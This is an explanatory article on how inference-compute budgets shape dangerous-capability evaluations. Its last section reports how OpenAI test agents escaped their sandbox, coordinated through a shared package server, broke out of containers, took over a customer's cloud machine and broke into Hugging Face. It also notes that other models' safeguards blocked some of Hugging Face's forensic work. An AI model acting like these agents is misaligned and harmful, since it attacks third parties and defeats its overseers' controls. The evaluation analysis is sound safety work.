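# AI agents that spend inference compute on getting around test restrictions, and what this means for measuring dangerous capabilities

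## What a dangerous capability evaluation measures, and where inference compute comes in

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests, and so do government bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Some tests are lists of questions with an answer key. In others, including the more demanding tests of hacking ability, the evaluators give the model a computer, a hard problem and an allowance of computing power, and let it work until it succeeds or the allowance runs out. The result depends on the size of that allowance and on what the model uses it for.

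### Agents, tokens and inference compute

Such a test examines a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. On its own, the model can only write. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a model combined with surrounding software, a set of tools, and a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. When the model writes a command, the software runs it on a computer and returns the output to the model as new text. The report treats the loop as the defining feature. A model that answers a single prompt has one try, whereas an agent can see an approach fail and switch to another. This makes long problems manageable, but it also makes it harder to predict what the agent will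 do.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce output while working on a task. Some evaluators call it "test-time compute", and they usually measure it in tokens, money or time. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Each token takes some computation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much work a model has done. A developer pays for training once, but inference compute is an expense every time someone uses the model, and whoever runs the model decides how much to allow.

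That decision matters more than it did a few years ago. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains in ability came largely from bigger models and more training data, but recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computation when the model is used. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning as tokens before they answer.

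An agent can also use the same number of tokens in different ways. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes tokens used to carry out steps of the task from tokens used for planning and checking, and one long attempt from several shorter ones made in parallel. A run is a single attempt by one agent at one task. Its transcript is the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and its token budget is the maximum number of tokens the agent may use.

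### One task from prompt to score

Many tests of hacking ability borrow their format from capture-the-flag competitions for security specialists. The organisers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and teams have to find and exploit a weakness in the system to retrieve it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turns 40 tasks from four such competitions into a test for agents. It grades each task's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

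A run begins with a prompt that gives the goal (capture the flag on a particular server) and lists the task's files. The agent works in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own operating system and security tools. It can read, change and run the files there, and it can send requests over a small network to a second container, which is the target. In Zhang and colleagues' example task, the agent's copy of the files contains a dummy flag, and only the target holds the real one.

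This kind of arrangement is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems and the internet. Sandboxes differ in how closed they are. Zhang and colleagues gave some of their agents a web search tool, while other evaluators cut off all internet access for certain tasks.

The agent then works in a loop. At each step it writes a short reflection on the last output, an updated plan and some reasoning, and ends with either a command or an answer. The software executes any command and returns the output. The agent carries forward only the original prompt and its last three rounds of responses and outputs, so it can forget what it tried earlier unless it keeps notes.

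The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps and a single attempt, and capped the model's input at 6,000 tokens and its output at 2,000. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, another implementation of the same test, stops the agent by default after three wrong answers or 30 messages. Two laboratories could therefore report Cybench scores obtained under quite different limits.

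A program records 1 if the agent's answer matches the real flag or if the flag appears in the output of a command, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues also have a mode with partial credit, in which the agent answers a series of smaller questions on the way to the flag. In the ordinary mode, the model's success rate is the share of tasks scored 1, and scoring does not depend on how the agent obtained the flag.

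### Why evaluators test before release, with safeguards off

Developers want to know before release what protections a model will need. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after a security breach during one of the company's tests, gives this as a purpose of the company's cybersecurity evaluations, along with finding out what the models can do. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which commit them to particular measures once a model reaches a particular level of ability. These commitments have little force unless someone measures that level. Evaluation results can change a release even when they are inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* describes several developers that added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

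Governments also have an interest in how well these measurements work. AISI tests leading models and publishes results. In January 2026 the US centre, CAISI, published draft guidance on automated testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which draws on its experience evaluating advanced models together with American AI organisations.

The model in the test is often less restrained than the one customers get. Developers usually train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and they may also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block forbidden uses. These safeguards interfere with a test of hacking ability because a refusal scores 0, just as a failed attempt does. Zhang and colleagues stated in the prompt that the task was a legitimate security exercise, but two of their eight models still sometimes refused on ethical grounds. For an internal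 cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) used models that were less likely to refuse and left out the classifiers it runs in its products, in order to estimate the models' maximum capabilities.

Developers test models without safeguards because users regularly find prompts that get past them, and testing only the protected model would not show what those users could then do with it. Developers also can't work out which safeguards a model needs from a test in which the safeguards are already active. However, a model under test may have fewer restraints than any version on the market, so containment depends more on the sandbox.

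### Elicitation

Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the work evaluators do to get a model to show what it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the target as the score that reflects the full capabilities a motivated bad actor could probably reach with comparable effort. By that definition, a test result describes the model at a particular level of elicitation effort.

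Evaluators can try to elicit more capability from a model by training it further on the skill in question (fine-tuning), improving the prompt, or supplying better tools and supporting software. They can also raise the token budget or let the agent try again. In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at every task and kept the best. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published policies, quotes one framework that adds setups in which several agents work together and ties the resources for elicitation to those of the attackers the developer has in mind.

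Giving a model more tools does not always improve its results. When Zhang and colleagues gave their two strongest models web search or a more flexible way of using the computer, one model solved more tasks and the other solved fewer. They suggest that the extra options also made the work more complicated. Elicitation therefore partly involves finding what suits a given model, and evaluators who stop early risk under-elicitation, a result below what the model can do.

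### What a score is evidence of

A model's capability is what it can do under given conditions, and its propensity is how often it does something when it could. Measuring capability doesn't establish propensity, just as timing a locksmith at work doesn't establish how often he would open people's doors uninvited.

A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether an agent can do something harmful, such as break into a system, when evaluators ask it to. The transcripts can also contain evidence about propensity, meaning what the agent tends to do, because an agent with permission to attack one machine may or may not leave the others alone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to search transcripts of the institute's cybersecurity tests for actions that were outside a task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the analysis sometimes attempted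 such actions, but the more capable models did not do so more often. AISI's explanation is that the behaviour depends on training methods as well as raw ability. Evaluators therefore can't infer from a model's success rate how likely it is to stay within a task's limits.

Even as a measure of capability, a score has to be justified. Psychologists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, so they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its scores reflect the ability or trait it was built to measure. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates it with mathematics. People use a model's marks on a set of problems to judge whether it can do mathematics in general, well enough to file a tax return or price an insurance policy, but high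 marks on the set do not guarantee that.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 standard tests rank AI models. Two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less. But tests that supposedly measured different capabilities agreed about as well as tests that supposedly measured the same one. One test of social bias produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, so it may actually measure reasoning.

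A capture-the-flag task is meant to measure skill at breaking into computer systems, and the evidence of that skill is a string of characters. The string is good evidence only if the agent needed the skill to get it. An agent that looks up a published solution also scores 1. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report finding cases of this in CAISI's old transcripts, including some from Cybench runs. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how its designers built it, which makes the result less valid. Cheating makes a score too high, but a score can also be too low if the test stops an agent that has the skill before it can finish.

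### Two effects of compute

Inference compute affects both errors. Too little of it hides ability. AISI estimates, from cybersecurity and software tasks, that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. Under a cap of one million tokens, an agent can make a full attempt at the minute-long tasks but is cut off on the longer ones, so its failures on those are weak evidence about its skill. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Cybench, where OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty response under the cap of 2,000 output tokens, presumably because its reasoning had used them up. Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768; otherwise those blanks would have counted as failures at hacking. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators report a capability curve, which shows a model's success rate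 at a range of budgets, instead of a single figure.

However, a larger budget also lets the agent look for solutions that the test's designers did not intend. An agent limited to 15 steps soon runs out if it gets stuck, but one with tens of millions of tokens can exhaust the approaches the designers had in mind and still have much of its budget left. It may then turn to whatever else it can reach, such as the scoring software, the network or the machine running the sandbox. Evaluators who raise the budget to avoid underestimating a model therefore risk overestimating it, and the agent may also act on systems outside the test.

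This second effect became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" on getting from a sandbox to the internet during a cybersecurity test. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

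## How test results change with the compute budget

OpenAI's models could spend that much compute because the test allowed it. Evaluators have a reason to allow large budgets, since small ones can hide what a model is able to do. In 2026 several groups tested the same models on the same tasks at a range of budgets. On many tasks, including hacking tasks, the models showed abilities at larger budgets that they had not shown at smaller ones.

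### The capability curve

To draw a capability curve, evaluators give an agent a large budget and record how many tokens it has used when it first solves a task. From those records they can work out the success rate at every smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, put this in a formula. If run i ends with the score sᵢ and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens, then its own curve at budget t is

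Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 if t < κᵢ.

The capability curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times. It fails once and succeeds in the other three runs, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens. Its success rate is 25% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million.

Evaluators usually plot scores against the compute budget on a logarithmic scale, so a straight rising line means that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. If the line is still rising where the test stopped, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat line is harder to interpret, because a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it.

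Some results change abruptly with the budget. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs on a set of construction tasks, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The enforced limit mattered, rather than the one stated in the prompt, since the agent also passed all four runs in a small control batch where the software enforced the new limit but the prompt still gave the old one.

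### One long run or many short ones

Evaluators can add compute in two ways. They can give the agent one longer run (serial compute), in which it can read error messages, revise its plan and build on earlier work. They can also give it more separate runs that share no information (parallel compute), and count the task as solved if any run succeeds.

The arithmetic of separate runs is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

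1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, in ten attempts and about 87% in a hundred. A 2% success rate therefore does little to deter an attacker who needs to get in only once and whose failures alert nobody.

The formula applies to the success rate on a single task, and using an average over many tasks can give the wrong result. Suppose the agent succeeds 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is again 2%, but with a hundred attempts at each task the agent would solve about 49% of the tasks, not the 87% that the formula gives for a 2% success rate.

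With a fixed total budget of B tokens, more runs means shorter runs. One run of B tokens succeeds with probability p(B), and k runs of B/k tokens each succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k. If a run of 5 million tokens succeeds 2% of the time and a run of 50 million succeeds 30% of the time, ten short runs have an 18% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for the single long run. If no agent could finish the task in 5 million tokens, p(B/k) is zero and repetition does not help.

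### What ten failures can rule out

Evaluators often have only a handful of runs, but they can use the same formula to estimate how high an agent's true success rate could be. Suppose an agent fails all ten of its runs. If its true success rate were 26%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%. An agent with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about a third of the time.

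If all n runs fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With five runs, a common number in this field, the bound is 45%. An evaluator would need about 149 runs without a success to lower it to 2%, and even at a 2% success rate, at least one of a hundred attempts would probably succeed.

A perfect record over a small number of runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent has to break into and work through in stages. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, which is compatible with a true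 rate as low as 78%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Even if it made only five attempts, its true rate would be unlikely to exceed 45%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is clearly higher, although neither rate is known precisely.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, have made the broadest measurement of capability curves so far, using seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Five are public: TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), the hard version of HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many subjects). The other two are AISI's own: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

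The public benchmark results cover six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results for the two hacking tests come from earlier AISI data on ten and five models respectively. Together, the tests cover 12 different models.

The agents had three simple kinds of help. The first was a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the public benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. The budgets for the hacking tests were 50 and 100 million. The second was context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part and continued. The third was permission to submit up to 999 answers in one run, though a separate model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

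The public benchmarks came in two versions. In one, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted every task five times in each version, for nearly 24,000 runs in all.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top of the usual budget range (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain between the two | Curves at the largest budget |
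|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | newer models mostly still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | most had levelled off |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | mixed |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | all six had levelled off early |
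| AISI capture-the-flag | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given | all ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given | three of five models still rising |

The gains depend on where the comparison starts. On TerminalBench, scores rose 1.3 points when the budget grew by only about a third, and every model was still improving when the runs ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these two software benchmarks when the budget grows from 1 to 10 million tokens. The averages also hide large differences between models, which on FrontierMath were 11 points in either direction. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each one is worth more than 8 points.

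A model's results can stop improving with more compute for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) both stopped improving before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability after a few steps, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the range.

McFadyen and colleagues then separated three ways in which newer models could improve: reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs for them). Reach grew from one generation to the next on all six benchmarks other than The Last Ones, which is a single task. Reliability improved on five of the six, and efficiency on four. A test with a small budget would miss part of this progress, because some of the newly reachable tasks take many tokens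 to solve.

#### Second tries and separate runs

Letting the agent resubmit answers raised scores on all five public benchmarks, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the agent whether its answer was right made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

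Splitting the token budget across ten runs helped much more on some tasks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, at the full token cap, the success rate was 42% with one long run and 61% with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget raised the rate only from 67% to 70%, and the ten runs did better than the single run only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. This fits the formula, because an exam question takes so little working time that a tenth of the budget is enough for a proper attempt, while an agent repairing software needs a long run to have any chance.

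Newer models gained less from splitting the compute budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models did better with one long run than with ten short ones. An evaluator who tests such a model with many short attempts may therefore underestimate it, even if the total budget is large.

### Hacking tasks

Until late 2025, evaluators of hacking ability had some reason to keep token budgets small. Many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI and the security company Irregular published in March 2026, reports that models from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

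AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each on its own private tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The overall success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so raising the budget from 50 to 250 million would add about as many points as raising it from 10 to 50 million.

AISI notes that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, although models using the same type of software differed in how well they used a large budget.

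Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill for this.

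Newer models also got further on the company network. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run at any budget completed 22. On the industrial system, though, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Those results were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's other range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, these scores do not establish which model was better at The Last Ones.

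### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

AISI estimated how many tokens a task needs using 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI abilities. For each task, it took the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens grew as a power of the time a person needs for the task, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. Since this holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI concludes that longer tasks require more tokens and that wasted effort is only part of the explanation.

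A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under a cap of 10 million, all of them would fail, and even a hundred repeats of the test would not distinguish the more capable models from the rest.

Some failures on long tasks have causes other than the cap. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied a family of smaller models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. Output length grew as a power of problem size, much as in AISI's data, and the chance of a correct answer fell approximately exponentially. Larger problems require more tokens and also give a model more chances to make mistakes.

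#### The effect on time horizons

These effects also apply to time horizons, a popular summary of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the token cap makes a model fail long tasks it would otherwise complete, the curve drops sooner, which shortens the horizon.

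A larger compute budget can raise test results substantially. AISI estimated that the most capable models had a time horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent but less capable model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Progress also looks faster with a larger budget. For models from the year before the analysis, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. AISI's earlier estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 used the 2.5-million-token budget.

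AISI still caps its long-running series at 2.5 million tokens. The cap keeps older and newer models comparable, and without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The tasks have become too short. When AISI described the suite in May 2026, the longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. The 14-hour horizon is therefore longer than any of those tasks, which makes it much less certain than the finding that a larger budget lengthens the horizon.

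### Why newer models gain more

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation for the change in recent models. During training, models have a limit on the compute they can use for each task. Early reasoning models probably stopped improving at about that limit. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, for example, would have done no better with a million. Some recent models seem to keep improving far beyond their training limit, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks developers began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

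If he is right, evaluators no longer have a natural point at which to stop raising the budget. In the older case, testing with somewhat more compute than the training maximum would have shown nearly everything the model could do. Now results may keep improving well past that maximum. Outsiders also do not know how much compute a developer allowed per task in training.

Results from autumn 2026 suggest that the newest models also do more with the same number of tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the easy, medium and hard challenges, and its successful runs cost much less at the same assumed price per token. Most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

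A budget that suits one model may be wrong for another, so the choice of budget can affect which model looks better. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models at seven token budgets on three benchmarks, and on every benchmark the best model changed with the budget.

A single model's strengths and weaknesses can also change with the compute budget. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks meant to be the right difficulty for another model. When one agent had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and it improved most on the kind of task where it had done worst. The agent could only find out how hard a draft was for the other model by running that model on it, and 45 minutes was too short to do this and adjust the draft.

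### Where extra compute stops helping

More compute does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most when agents can check their own work, by running a program or testing an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. HealthBench offers no such check. But McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple supporting software throughout, and they leave open whether different software would have produced better results with the same number of tokens.

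Working longer can also make an agent's answers worse, but the usual curve cannot show this. The formula above counts a success from the moment it occurs, whatever the agent does next, so the curve can only rise or stay flat. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by the agent's first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solutions that break the rules also push the curve up, because they count the same as legitimate ones.

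Scores that rely on feedback about correctness also call for caution, because many real users would not have that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. Hacking is often similar, since an intruder can usually tell whether a login has worked. Someone seeking a model's help with a biological weapon would have no comparable way to test each answer, so a score that relied on such feedback would overstate the help they could get.

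Published scores often come without the information readers need to make any of these allowances. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards with results on the public benchmarks, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit.

Evaluators would like to use runs with smaller compute budgets to estimate how agents would score with large ones, and AISI is working on methods for this. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested a version of the idea on agents doing research tasks. Forecasters, including two advanced AI models, saw the first 5 to 20% of a single run and had to predict its later progress. None did better than assuming the score would not change. Progress came in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches, during which the AI models kept predicting gains that did not come. When they saw several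 runs of each task, they were better at judging which tasks still had room for improvement, and their accuracy rose with the number of runs.

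## How OpenAI's agents found a way to the internet during a test in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hard hacking test to tens of thousands of agents and let many of them work for days. The company had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Most of what is known about the case comes from an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published on 26 August 2026. METR carried out its investigation with Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks.

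### What ExploitGym measures

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that academic researchers designed with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws, all since repaired, in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent receives the program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use the flaw to run its own code on a separate target, and it proves it has done so by retrieving a flag it could not otherwise read.

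The original benchmark requires an agent to retrieve the flag through an assigned flaw. Real software often has several flaws, and some are easier to use than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore had another AI agent read the transcript of each successful run and reject attacks that took a different route. On 58 transcripts that human experts also assessed, one such judge agreed with the experts every time and another agreed 56 times. OpenAI's version of the test had no judge, as METR later learned, so an agent needed only the correct flag to pass, though the agents did not know this.

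Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because not every flaw can be exploited and Wang and colleagues did not have a working solution for each task. According to METR, they estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The second figure may be lower because an agent could pass some tasks through a flaw other than the assigned one.

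Wang and colleagues, who created the benchmark, also had evidence that longer runs would reveal more ability. They normally allowed two hours per task. When they extended the limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well beyond the second hour. OpenAI went further and gave its agents a range of token budgets, some far larger than its products allow.

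### Models, network access and safeguards

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. The research model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

The agents had no direct internet access. Wang and colleagues had also restricted their agents' network access, partly to stop them from finding answers on the web. OpenAI's agents could install software through a package server inside the company's network, which downloaded packages from public sources and stored copies. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they shared the package server, which gave them a point of contact.

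Besides removing the classifiers and making the models less likely to refuse, OpenAI ran the test without two other protections that its products have, which are standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before the software executes them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its coding product could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. The test prompt did set one clear limit: agents had to use the assigned flaw and would fail if they used any other approach.

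### Warning signs in May and June

The first signs appeared in training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files and the training run blocked internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, creating an improvised message board. The agents did not have to break into anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login details for installing software.

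By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network and raised an alert. Staff traced the scanning to the run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

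The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. While investigating the outage, staff discovered that the agents had administrator access. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins, built a replacement and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

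OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. It has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Roughly three hours later, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt package server.

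OpenAI gave no figure in July or August for the "substantial amount of inference compute" its models used to reach the internet, and METR's report gives none either. METR notes that OpenAI removed some quantities from the published text to protect its intellectual property, including details of the agents' budgets and the length of their transcripts. The public version says only that the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined averaged 3 million tokens, they would total about 4 billion. That total would include ordinary work on the tasks and everything the agents did once they were online, so it would not show how much compute they needed to get out.

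The agents soon began communicating again. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, late on 8 July, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through the package server instead. Agents also took over a computing environment that an outside customer was renting from a cloud provider, which gave them a more convenient connection.

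By then the agents were dividing up the work. One that was running out of budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The agents developed rules for sharing resources, including a way to veto one another's plans. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others.

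On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face that were exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

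Of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The disclosures of 16 and 21 July

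Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not identified the model or established whether the attackers were using a commercial service or a downloaded model. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but their safeguards blocked some of the work, so it turned to a model called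 GLM. These safeguards slowed the investigation of an attack by agents whose own safeguards OpenAI had switched off.

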